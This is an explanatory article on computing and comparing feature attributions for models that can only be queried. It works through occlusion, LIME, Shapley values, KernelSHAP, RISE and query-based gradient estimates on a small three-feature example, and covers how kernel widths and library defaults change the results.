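# Comparing feature attributions when a model can only be queried: which methods agree, and how to measure disagreement

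## What is a feature attribution, and what can be learned from queries alone?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. Suppose a bank's model takes an applicant's income, debts and age and returns a probability of 0.82 that the applicant will repay a loan. An attribution for this applicant has three numbers, one each for income, debts and age. A large positive number for income means the income raised the probability a lot, and a negative number for debts means the debts lowered it.

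People compute attributions mostly to check whether a model relies on the features it should. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) gives the example of models that pick up on watermarks because only certain classes of training data carry them. Such a model can do well in the laboratory but fail elsewhere. An attribution that gives the watermark the largest values would reveal that the model relies on it.

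Many attribution methods need access to a model's internals, which outsiders seldom have. Most high-performing language models are proprietary and accessible only through closed interfaces, according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). Customers, auditors and academics can often choose inputs and read outputs but see nothing else of the model. This is query-only access, also called black-box access in much of the literature. Several attribution methods work under this restriction, but they do not always agree.

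### One number per feature, for one score

In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), a model f takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) with d features and returns a single number f(x), the score. An attribution is a vector φ of d numbers, in which φi is the signed contribution of feature i to that score. It is local because it concerns one input, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It is also post hoc, because the investigator computes it for a finished model that was not designed with explanation in mind.

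Many methods aim at a further property, completeness. The contributions should add up to the difference between the score of the input and the score of some reference input x′:

φ1 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness, which not every method satisfies, puts the contributions in the same unit as the model's score. If the score is a probability, a contribution of 0.2 is 0.2 of probability, and the investigator can check the sum. Even so, an attribution describes only the model. The number for income describes how the bank's model responded to income, and doesn't show whether a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay.

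The score is a choice too. An image classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand probabilities, and the investigator has to pick one, often that of the predicted class. Some then convert the probability p into log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are zero at p = 0.5 and have no upper or lower limit. Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. When a model is nearly certain, any one feature seems to add little on the probability scale because the probability can't rise much further. If the investigator removes features one at a time from the same input, the drops rank in the same order on both scales, since log-odds rise whenever probabilities do. The ranking can change when a method averages over many different removals.

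### The investigator chooses the features

In tabular data, the columns are the obvious features. In images and text, features can be defined in more than one way. A typical input to an image classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and few people want an explanation that long. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the model's scores for altered inputs, therefore groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and treats each region as one feature. Cai and Wunder object that this grouping cuts the image along its edges. Classifiers use edges and contours, so the cut can split an informative contour between two regions or group it with irrelevant pixels.

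In text, the units can range from word fragments to whole documents. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. They start with coarse units and split only a few of them, such as the sentences with the largest attributions. They also let the investigator exempt parts of the prompt, such as a fixed heading like "Context:", which then receive no attribution.

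Coarse features take fewer queries to study and are easier to read, but they don't show how the parts inside each feature contribute. They also limit comparison, because we can compare an attribution over sentences with one over words number by number only after adding up the word scores or splitting the sentence scores.

### What comes back from a query

Definitions of black-box access differ over what the investigator may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put sampling probabilities in a "grey-box" category with other partial views of a model's workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats access to log-probabilities as a separate level. Cai and Wunder use a broader definition, in which the investigator can use only the model's input and output interfaces, but the outputs may include a numerical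 confidence. The broader definition suits attribution better, because attribution depends most on how finely the output registers a change in the input.

With full probabilities, even a slight change in the input will usually show up in the score. This works for generated text as well as for classes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues hold the model's original answer fixed and compute the average log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words) under an altered prompt:

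S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yt | y1, …, yt−1, x)

Here ℓ is the length of the answer and yt is its t-th token. If removing a sentence from the prompt makes the original answer much less probable, that sentence gets a large attribution. The calculation needs the probability of each token in the original answer, even those that are very unlikely under the altered prompt, so the method assumes access to the model's outputs for its entire vocabulary.

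Some interfaces return only a few log-probabilities. OpenAI's archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the log-probability of each token the model produced, plus those of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. If the token of interest is not on that list, the investigator learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest on the list. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the produced token.

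A label without a probability gives even less information. The simplest score is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, and most alterations of the input leave it at 1. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, get a more graded score by measuring how far apart the returned class and the correct class are in WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. Labelling a cat as a dog then counts as a smaller change than labelling it as a lorry.

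When a model returns only text, the investigator has to turn that text into a number. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the answer to the altered prompt with the original answer, for example by measuring the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) or by asking another model whether one answer implies the other. In their tests, some of these text-only scores led to attributions close to those from log-probabilities, though this depended on the model and the task. The models that allowed this comparison had 306 and 770 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. Text-only attributions also reflect any biases in the method used to compare answers. If the model samples its answers at random, the same prompt can produce different texts, so part of any measured drop in the score may be due to chance.

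### Queries are the unit of cost

Each altered input requires one run of the model, and commercial interfaces charge for each run. Researchers therefore compare query-only methods by the number of runs they need. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tests three image methods by computing an explanation with each from 13,000 runs per image, then measuring how closely the same method can match that explanation with fewer runs. For an image divided into 49 regions, *Less is More* (2025) reports that a standard greedy ranking of the regions takes up to 2,500 queries and its proposed method takes up to 1,660. Sending the queries in batches can shorten the wait but does not necessarily reduce the number of runs charged for.

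Each feature is either present or absent, so d features allow 2^d combinations. Three features allow 8, twenty allow about a million, and 49 allow more than 500 trillion. Except for very small inputs, a query-only attribution method therefore has to test a sample of the combinations or a narrow selection of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do both in their variant of LIME. They cap the number of queries at a multiple of the number of features (for example, ten queries per feature) and alter only a few features at a time.

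### What stays out of reach

Some procedures are impossible with queries alone, however many queries are allowed. Backpropagation computes the slope of the score in each input value by working backwards through a network's layers, so it requires access to those layers. Queries can at best approximate the slopes. A well-known check on attribution methods also requires access to the model's internals. It randomises the model's weights to see whether the attribution changes, as it should if it reflects what the model has learned. Retraining is impossible too, so the investigator cannot remove a feature by training a separate model without it, which is one of the cleaner ways to do so.

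One workaround is to compute the attribution on a different model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes a fixed answer from a closed language model and computes the attribution for that answer on a smaller open one. The result describes the smaller model, and showing that it also holds for the closed model requires further evidence.

Query-only methods also cannot, even in principle, distinguish two models that return the same output for every input, however differently the models work inside. Cai and Wunder consider this a desirable property of an attribution method and call it implementation invariance. It can be a drawback for an auditor because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

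Casper and colleagues consider black-box explanations frequently misleading, partly because they can fail to identify which features caused the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for queries on the grounds that their results are certain to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. These positions are more compatible than they look, because every recorded output is real behaviour of the model. The doubtful step is using outputs on altered inputs to infer which feature mattered in the original input.

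### Absent features, masks and baselines

The usual alteration is to remove features, but most models need a value for every feature, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe in *Explaining by Removing*. For example, a loan model that takes three columns cannot run on two. The investigator therefore replaces the removed feature with something else, such as a zero, a patch of grey, the column's average, or values drawn from other real inputs. If the values are drawn from other inputs, the score is an average over the draws. With text, the investigator can often delete the words instead. An absent feature is one that the investigator has deleted or replaced in this way, so that the model cannot use its original value. The baseline is the value or input that replaces absent features.

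A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present (1) and which are absent (0). Applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to the input (x1, x2, x3) with baseline (x1′, x2′, x3′) produces (x1, x2′, x3). Querying the model with this altered input gives the score for that mask. Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, many of them attribution methods, differ only in how they remove features, which score they study and how they summarize the results.

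A feature's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed and the score has risen by 1, so the two features share the credit. If the baseline is (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so it gets all the credit. Replacing feature values can also create inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's scores for those inputs may mean little.

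### A small example with a redundant pair

Three features are enough to make the methods disagree. Take the function

f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 + 0.3·x3

and explain its score at the input (1, 1, 1), with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. Because the input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, each mask is identical to the altered input it produces. Eight queries cover every case:

| Present among x1 and x2 | Score with x3 absent | Score with x3 present |
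|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.3 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1.3 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1.3 |
| both | 1 | 1.3 |

The features x1 and x2 are redundant. Either one adds 1 to the score, and having both adds no more than having one. Two sentences in a prompt that state the same fact could behave like this, as could two columns of a medical table that record the same test. The third feature always adds 0.3, whether or not the others are present.

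Even in this example, a feature's apparent effect depends on what the interface returns. Suppose it returned only a label, "yes" when f exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Both columns of the table would then read no, yes, yes, yes, and x3 would appear to have no effect. If the threshold were 1.2 instead, the answer would never be "yes" without x3.

The eight values also fit the function max(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3. The two functions differ only between the corners. For example, with x1 and x2 both at 0.5 and x3 at 0, f is 0.75 and the alternative is 0.5. An investigator therefore has to try intermediate values, rather than only making features wholly present or wholly absent, to tell which function is behind the interface.

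An attribution for this input has to account for the score's rise from 0 to 1.3. Removing x1 or x2 alone leaves the score at 1.3. Removing x3 alone lowers it to 1, and removing x1 and x2 together lowers it to 0.3. Attribution methods disagree about which feature mattered most, even though these values contain no noise and no combination is missing.

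## How do occlusion, LIME and Shapley methods work?

Occlusion, LIME, Shapley methods and RISE all start from the model's scores on masked inputs. They differ in which masks they use and how they turn the scores into one number per feature. On the three-feature example, these choices alone produce attributions as different as (0, 0, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and (1.15, 1.15, 1.05).

### Occlusion removes one feature at a time

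Occlusion is the simplest of these methods:

1. Query the model with the original input and record the score f(x).
2. Make feature i absent, keep all the others, and query again.
3. Take the drop in score as the attribution: φi = f(x) − f(x without feature i).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every feature.

This takes d + 1 queries for d features. An occlusion value is the effect of losing one feature while keeping the rest.

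Occlusion gets its name from work on images. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position, to check whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the model's top label became "tennis ball".

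When occlusion uses a sliding square, the features overlap, and the number of queries depends on the step between positions. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, that gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions if the square stays inside the frame. The size of the square also affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes between 10 and 90 pixels and recommends 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

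In the example, removing x3 lowers the score by 0.3, but removing only x1 or only x2 doesn't change it, so occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.3). These values add up to 0.3, although the score rose by 1.3 from the baseline. The missing 1.0 comes from x1 and x2, either of which is enough to produce it. If the investigator treats the two as a single feature and removes them together, the pair gets 1.0. In an image, a larger square can cover two redundant parts at once if they are close together.

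### LIME fits a linear model to many masked inputs

LIME removes several features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to approximate a complicated model near one input with a model simple enough to read. For text and images it works as follows:

1. Draw N random masks. For each one, choose at random how many features to keep, and then which.
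2. Query the model with each masked input.
3. Give each mask z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input: π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²). The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight shrinks.
4. Find the linear model g(z) = w0 + w1·z1 + … + wd·zd with the smallest weighted squared error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients w1 to wd are the attribution.

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit the linear model to those K features only.

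LIME queries the model N times, and the investigator chooses N. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time, took about ten minutes.

A LIME coefficient is the slope of the fitted model for one feature, which is how much the score rises, on average over the weighted masks, when that feature goes from absent to present. The example is small enough to use all eight masks instead of a random sample. If the masks have equal weight, the coefficient is the mean score with the feature present minus the mean score with it absent. With x1 present, the scores are 1, 1.3, 1 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.15. With x1 absent, they are 0, 0.3, 1 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.65. The coefficient for x1 is therefore 0.5, and the same calculation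 gives 0.5 for x2 and 0.3 for x3.

The fit isn't perfect, because a linear model can't represent the redundancy between x1 and x2. The fitted model predicts its intercept, 0.25, at the baseline, where the true score is 0, and 1.55 at the input, where the true score is 1.3. It accounts for 70% of the variance in the eight scores.

### Narrowing LIME's weighting leads to occlusion

The kernel width decides how much the masks far from the input count. In the example, let D be the Euclidean distance between a mask and the complete mask (1, 1, 1), so that D² is the number of absent features. A mask with k absent features then has weight exp(−k/σ²), and the coefficients work out as

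w1 = w2 = 1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²)), w3 = 0.3

| Kernel width σ | x1 | x2 | x3 | Linear model's value at the input (true score 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited (equal weights) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

As σ shrinks, masks with two or three absent features get negligible weight compared with those with one. The fit then effectively depends only on the original input and the three inputs with a single feature missing, which are the inputs occlusion uses. A linear model can fit those four scores exactly, and its slopes are occlusion's values.

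The ranking of the features changes at a width of about 1.09: x1 and x2 tie for first above it, and x3 is first below it. A LIME result therefore means little unless the width is reported with it. Two investigators who chose different widths could run LIME on the same model and input, without any sampling error, and disagree about the most important feature.

### Shapley values average over every order of adding features

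The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's profit among the members. A member's contribution usually depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages over every order in which the members could join. With features in place of members, the procedure is:

1. Start from the baseline, with every feature absent.
2. Add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in score when it enters.
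3. Repeat for all possible orders and average each feature's credits.

The three features in the example can be added in six orders. In three of them x1 enters before x2, and in the other three it enters after. Whichever of the two enters first raises the score by 1, and the other adds nothing. The third feature always adds 0.3. The average contributions are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that are already present when feature i enters. Writing v(S) for the score when only the features in S are present, and |S| for their number, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give it as

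φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. For x1, the possible sets are: no feature, x2 alone, x3 alone, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and adding x1 to them changes the score by 1, 0, 1 and 0. The total is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5.

Within any single order, the credits add up to the whole rise from the baseline's score to the input's. Shapley values are the averages of these credits, so they add up to the same rise, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3. Neither occlusion nor LIME guarantees this. In the table above, the LIME coefficients for σ = 1 add up to 0.84.

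The exact calculation requires scoring every mask, which takes 2^d queries. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) notes that this is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every model. Most Shapley values for models with more than a handful of features are therefore estimates.

### Sampling orders gives an estimate

One way to estimate Shapley values is to follow the same procedure with m random orders instead of all of them. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* lists a 1960 work by Mann and Shapley among the early sampling methods.

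Evaluating m orders of d features takes md + 1 queries, according to *Selective Explanations* (2024). One query gives the baseline's score, which all the orders share, and each order then takes d more. Every order also ends with the complete input, so storing that score reduces the total to m(d − 1) + 2. For an image with 49 regions and 100 orders, the two counts are 4,901 and 4,802.

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes a variant that estimates the value of one feature at a time. For feature i, it draws a random order, includes only the features that come before i, and compares the scores with and without i. Each draw takes two queries and is used for only one feature, so M draws for each of d features take 2Md queries. These estimates may not add up to the total change in score, whereas those from complete orders always do.

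Shapley estimates from sampled orders are correct on average, but a single run can be far off. In the example, the estimate for x1 is the fraction of sampled orders in which x1 enters before x2. A single order therefore gives x1 either 0 or 1, although its Shapley value is 0.5, while every order gives x3 its correct value of 0.3. Sampling error is largest for features whose effect depends on which others are present.

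### KernelSHAP gets Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee found that Shapley values are also the coefficients of a linear fit like LIME's, provided the masks have particular weights. For a mask with k of the d features present, the weight is

μ(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features present. The formula divides by zero for the empty mask and the complete one, so their weights are infinite. The linear model must therefore match the scores of the baseline x′ and the input exactly. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write these requirements as constraints:

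w0 = f(x′) and w1 + … + wd = f(x) − f(x′)

The second constraint makes the attributions add up, but some software only approximates it. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, describes replacing the infinite weights with a large number such as one million.

KernelSHAP turns this into a method for larger inputs:

1. Query the input and the baseline.
2. Draw n masks at random, with probabilities proportional to μ, and query each one.
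3. Find the coefficients with the smallest squared error that satisfy the constraints.

With a single baseline, this takes n + 2 queries instead of 2^d. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries than sampling orders does. The result still varies with the masks drawn. Fitting the regression to all 2^d masks would give the exact Shapley values.

These weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014, one seventieth as much. KernelSHAP therefore gives the most weight to masks that are nearly empty or nearly complete. LIME's weights fall as more features are removed, so nearly empty masks count least. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compares the two weightings and reports that the choice significantly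 affects how the methods divide credit for non-linear effects. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the comparison to occlusion, which it also treats as a linear fit over its own set of masks.

In the example, the six masks between the empty and the complete one all have the same weight, 1/3. The intercept is 0 and the coefficients must add up to 1.3. Since x1 and x2 are interchangeable, both have some coefficient b, which leaves 1.3 − 2b for x3. The squared errors over the six masks add up to

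2(b − 1)² + 2(2b − 1)² + 2b²

This is smallest at b = 0.5, so the answer is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.3).

LIME with equal weights gives the same numbers here only because no effect in the example involves more than two features at once. For the function x1·x2·x3, with the same input and baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. Equal-weight LIME gives each 1/4, so the three coefficients add up to 0.75, although the score rises by 1.

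When replacement values are drawn from a background sample, each mask takes several runs of the model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, applied KernelSHAP and LIME to a model that predicts from 12 features whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks with 40 background inputs each, or 60,000 runs of the model per explanation, while LIME used 5,000.

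### RISE averages the score when a pixel is present

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, produces a value for every pixel of an image and does not need the investigator to divide the image into regions first. Petsiuk and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Draw a small grid of zeros and ones, 7 by 7 in their experiments, with an equal chance of each.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions between the cells, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The result is a mask with values between 0 and 1.
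3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens some areas, and query the model.
4. Repeat for N masks and compute, for each pixel λ,

S(λ) = [ 1 / (N · E[M]) ] · Σ f(x ⊙ Mj) · Mj(λ)

Here Mj is the j-th mask, x ⊙ Mj is the darkened image, and E[M] is the average mask value. The smoothing avoids sharp artificial edges, which can change the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 classifier and 8,000 for ResNet50. If the interface returns every class probability, the same N queries produce maps for all classes.

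If the masks contain only zeros and ones, S(λ) estimates the mean score when the pixel is present, as Covert and colleagues point out. In the example, the mean score is 1.15 over the four masks with x1 present, 1.15 over the four with x2 present and 1.05 over the four with x3 present, so RISE gives (1.15, 1.15, 1.05).

These RISE values are average scores, not contributions. The mean score over all eight masks is 0.9, and a fourth feature that the model ignored would also get 0.9. A feature that lowers the score would get less than 0.9, but its value can still be positive. Subtracting 0.9 from the values in the example leaves (0.25, 0.25, 0.15), which is half of each equal-weight LIME coefficient. RISE and equal-weight LIME therefore rank these features identically, even though their raw values are very different.

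RISE values are easiest to use as a map that makes some areas of an image stand out. Petsiuk and colleagues looked at a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data, though the map shows only where the evidence for "cow" was.

RISE remains in use for current vision models. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, includes it and describes its maps as smooth and free of noise. The soft masks do make the maps smooth, but not always free of noise. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, show noisy maps and attribute the noise to the limited number of masks.

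### A LIME coefficient and a Shapley value have different units

Side by side, the methods differ in cost and in what their numbers measure:

| Method | Queries with one baseline | What the number measures | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | d + 1 | drop in score when only this feature is absent | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| LIME | N | slope of a weighted linear fit | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) with equal weights |
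| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | share of the total change from baseline to input | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Sampled orders | md + 1 | estimate of the Shapley value | near (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) with many orders |
| KernelSHAP | n + 2 | estimate of the Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) with all masks |
| RISE | N | mean score when this feature is present | (1.15, 1.15, 1.05) |

In the example, every feature is either absent or present, so LIME's slope per feature and the Shapley value are both changes in score. In tables of continuous values, LIME can instead vary a column such as income continuously and fit a slope to it. The coefficient is then the change in score per standard deviation of income in the training data, as Patel notes for his own LIME settings. The Shapley value is still the change in score due to the applicant having their actual income rather than the baseline income.

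Suppose a loan model's score rises by 0.1 for every standard deviation of income. One applicant's income is two standard deviations above average, and another's is two below. LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.1 for both, because the slope is the same everywhere. With average income as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.2 for the first applicant and −0.2 for the second. The two methods give opposite signs for the second applicant, but both describe the model correctly. LIME's coefficient means that more income would raise the score, and the Shapley value means that this applicant's low income has reduced it.

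Patel therefore divides each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions for that input before comparing sizes across the two methods. Rescaling removes the units, but a LIME coefficient is still a slope rather than a contribution. For an applicant with exactly average income, the Shapley value for income would be 0, while the LIME coefficient would still be 0.1 and might be the largest in the list.

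### Library defaults can change the result

The software that people use to run these methods makes further choices for them. For tables, the LIME library by default does not fit a slope to a continuous column at all. It sorts the column into quartiles and fits a coefficient to whether a sampled value falls in the same quartile as the input's value. In the loan example, this changes the number and its meaning (the figures assume that incomes follow a normal distribution):

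| | Income two standard deviations above average | Income two standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, binning off | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME, binning on (default) | about 0.17 | about −0.17 |
| Shapley value, average income as baseline | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Turning on LIME's binning reverses the sign for the second applicant. The coefficient then compares the applicant's quartile with the other three, which brings it closer to what a Shapley value measures. Binning also hides differences within a quartile, so an applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average would get the same −0.17. Patel turned binning off because his experiment tested the effect of binning a person's age, and LIME would otherwise have binned age in every condition.

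By default, the LIME library uses 5,000 samples for tables and 1,000 for images, and it fits the coefficients with ridge regression, which shrinks them slightly towards zero. The default kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 2.6 for 12 columns. With binning off, the library by default centres its samples on the average of the training data rather than on the input. The explanation is then local only because of the weighting, and few samples may lie near an unusual input.

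The KernelSHAP default with the largest effect is automatic feature selection. According to the current documentation of SHAP, a Python library for Shapley-value explanations, KernelSHAP keeps the top ten features by default. With 30 features, the other 20 get a value of exactly zero, even if the model uses them. LIME also returns at most ten features by default, but it selects them differently, so the two lists can contain different features.

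SHAP's default also changed in version 0.47.0, which introduced the limit of ten. Up to version 0.46, the library selected features with the statistical criterion AIC if it had tried less than 20% of the possible masks, and otherwise kept them all. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 and do not list the new limit among its breaking changes. So the same code can return different attributions before and after an upgrade. Patel switched the selection off, partly because exact zeros create ties in any ranking of the features. Switching it off also makes sense for anyone who wants Shapley values for all the features.

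The number of masks also depends on the software. For d features, SHAP's automatic setting is 2d + 2,048 masks, enough to cover every possible mask for up to 11 features. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more. KernelSHAP values for a nine-feature model can therefore be exact in SHAP but estimated in *kernelshap*.

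## Can gradient-based attributions be computed without access to gradients?

Queries can approximate a gradient. For a table with a dozen columns, the approximation is accurate and takes few queries, but for an image with 150,528 colour values it either takes a very large number of queries or is very noisy. It may still be worth trying on images because, according to *Self Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (2026), masking methods are often sensitive to how they mask and may lack spatial precision, while gradients give a value for each pixel.

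### Four attributions built from slopes

The gradient is the list of the score's slopes, one per feature. The slope ∂f/∂xi is the change in score per unit of change in feature i, with the other features held fixed. Four common attributions use it:

| Method | Attribution of feature i | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xi at the input x | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Gradient times input | xi · ∂f/∂xi | (0, 0, 0.3) |
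| SmoothGrad | mean of ∂f/∂xi at x + ε, over random noise ε | (0, 0, 0.3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (xi − xi′) · mean of ∂f/∂xi along the straight line from x′ to x | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |

In the example, the slopes in x1, x2 and x3 are 1 − x2, 1 − x1 and 0.3. At (1, 1, 1) the first two are zero, because x1 and x2 are redundant. SmoothGrad also gives zero for both, since its noise moves each input above and below 1 equally often and the slopes cancel. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. At a fraction α of the way, the slope in x1 is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the path, and the same holds for x2. The three values, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, add up to the full rise of 1.3, as Integrated Gradients guarantees for smooth functions.

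With access to the model's internals, computing each gradient takes one backward pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses 50 noisy copies per image for SmoothGrad and 100 or 300 steps for Integrated Gradients. Someone who can only query the model has to estimate the gradient at each of those copies or steps from the model's outputs.

### Finite differences change one feature at a time

The simplest way to estimate the gradient with respect to feature i is to raise that feature by a small step h, query the model again, and divide the change in score by h. This takes d + 1 queries for all d features. Stepping both up and down takes 2d queries and is more accurate on curved functions. For x² at x = 1, where the slope is 2, a one-sided step of 0.1 gives 2.1 and a two-sided step gives exactly 2.

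A smaller step reduces the error from curvature but magnifies the effect of any rounding in the output. If an interface rounds probabilities to four decimals, the difference between two scores can be wrong by 0.0001, so the slope can be wrong by 0.1 with a step of 0.001, but only by 0.001 with a step of 0.1. Image files also limit the step size. With 8 bits per colour channel, no step can be smaller than 1/255 of the range.

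*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) estimates Integrated Gradients by dividing the path into 100 intervals and averaging each slope over ten random steps rather than relying on one. For an input with nine features, like those in the paper's California housing data, this takes 91 queries at each of 101 points, or 9,191 in total. An image with 150,528 values would take about 15 million queries, even with a single one-sided step per value at 100 points.

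Small steps can also distinguish the example from max(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3, which masks cannot do. At (1, 1, 1), the second function has a slope of 1 when x1 increases and 0 when x1 decreases. SmoothGrad averages these slopes and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), compared with (0, 0, 0.3) for the example.

### Random noise changes every feature at once

A second estimate perturbs all the features together and works out afterwards which ones moved with the score. The derivation has four steps:

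1. Add normally distributed noise ε with standard deviation σ to every feature, and define the smoothed score fσ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where E is the average over the noise.
2. Write z for the noisy input x + ε. The smoothed score is then ∫ f(z) · π(z | x) dz, where π is the normal density centred on x. The input x now appears only in the density, whose formula the investigator knows.
3. Differentiate with respect to x. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, the slope list is ∇fσ(x) = E[ f(z) · ∇log π(z | x) ]. This is the log-likelihood trick.
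4. For normal noise, ∇log π(z | x) = (z − x)/σ² = ε/σ².

Averaging over n noisy queries gives the estimate

ĝ = (1 / nσ²) · Σ f(x + εj) · εj

If the score tends to be higher when noise raises a feature, that feature gets a positive slope. The formula uses only the scores and the noise the investigator added.

Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts, also relates ĝ to SmoothGrad. If f is differentiable, the expected value of ĝ equals the true gradient averaged over the noisy inputs, which is SmoothGrad. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their 2024 likelihood-ratio method, provided that the score times the noise density goes to zero far from the input. As the number of queries grows, ĝ therefore approaches SmoothGrad, as does one form of LIME, but ĝ approaches the plain gradient only if σ is also small.

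### The variance grows with the number of features

A linear score shows where the error comes from. Let f(x + ε) = c + g1·ε1 + … + gd·εd, where c is the score at the input and the g's are the true slopes. The contribution of a single query to the estimate of gi has variance

c²/σ² + (g1² + … + gd²) + gi²

The first term comes from the constant c, which is unrelated to any feature, and it grows as the noise shrinks. The second arises because all the features move at once, so the effects of the others obscure the effect of feature i. Idé and Abe prefer their one-feature-at-a-time slopes because the noise formula tends to have a much larger variance. When the score is linear, every finite difference is exact.

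Mirrored samples remove the constant. The investigator queries x + ε and x − ε and uses the difference:

[ f(x + ε) − f(x − ε) ] · ε / (2σ²)

In the example, with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 queries, the plain estimate of the slope in x3 has a standard error of about 0.41, larger than the slope itself (0.3). Arranging the same number of queries as 500 mirrored pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.02. Subtracting f(x) from every score also removes the constant and takes one extra query, but it doesn't cancel the curvature between x1 and x2, as mirroring does.

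Neither technique removes the second term. For a linear score without the constant, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is about

1 / √( 1 + (d + 1)/n )

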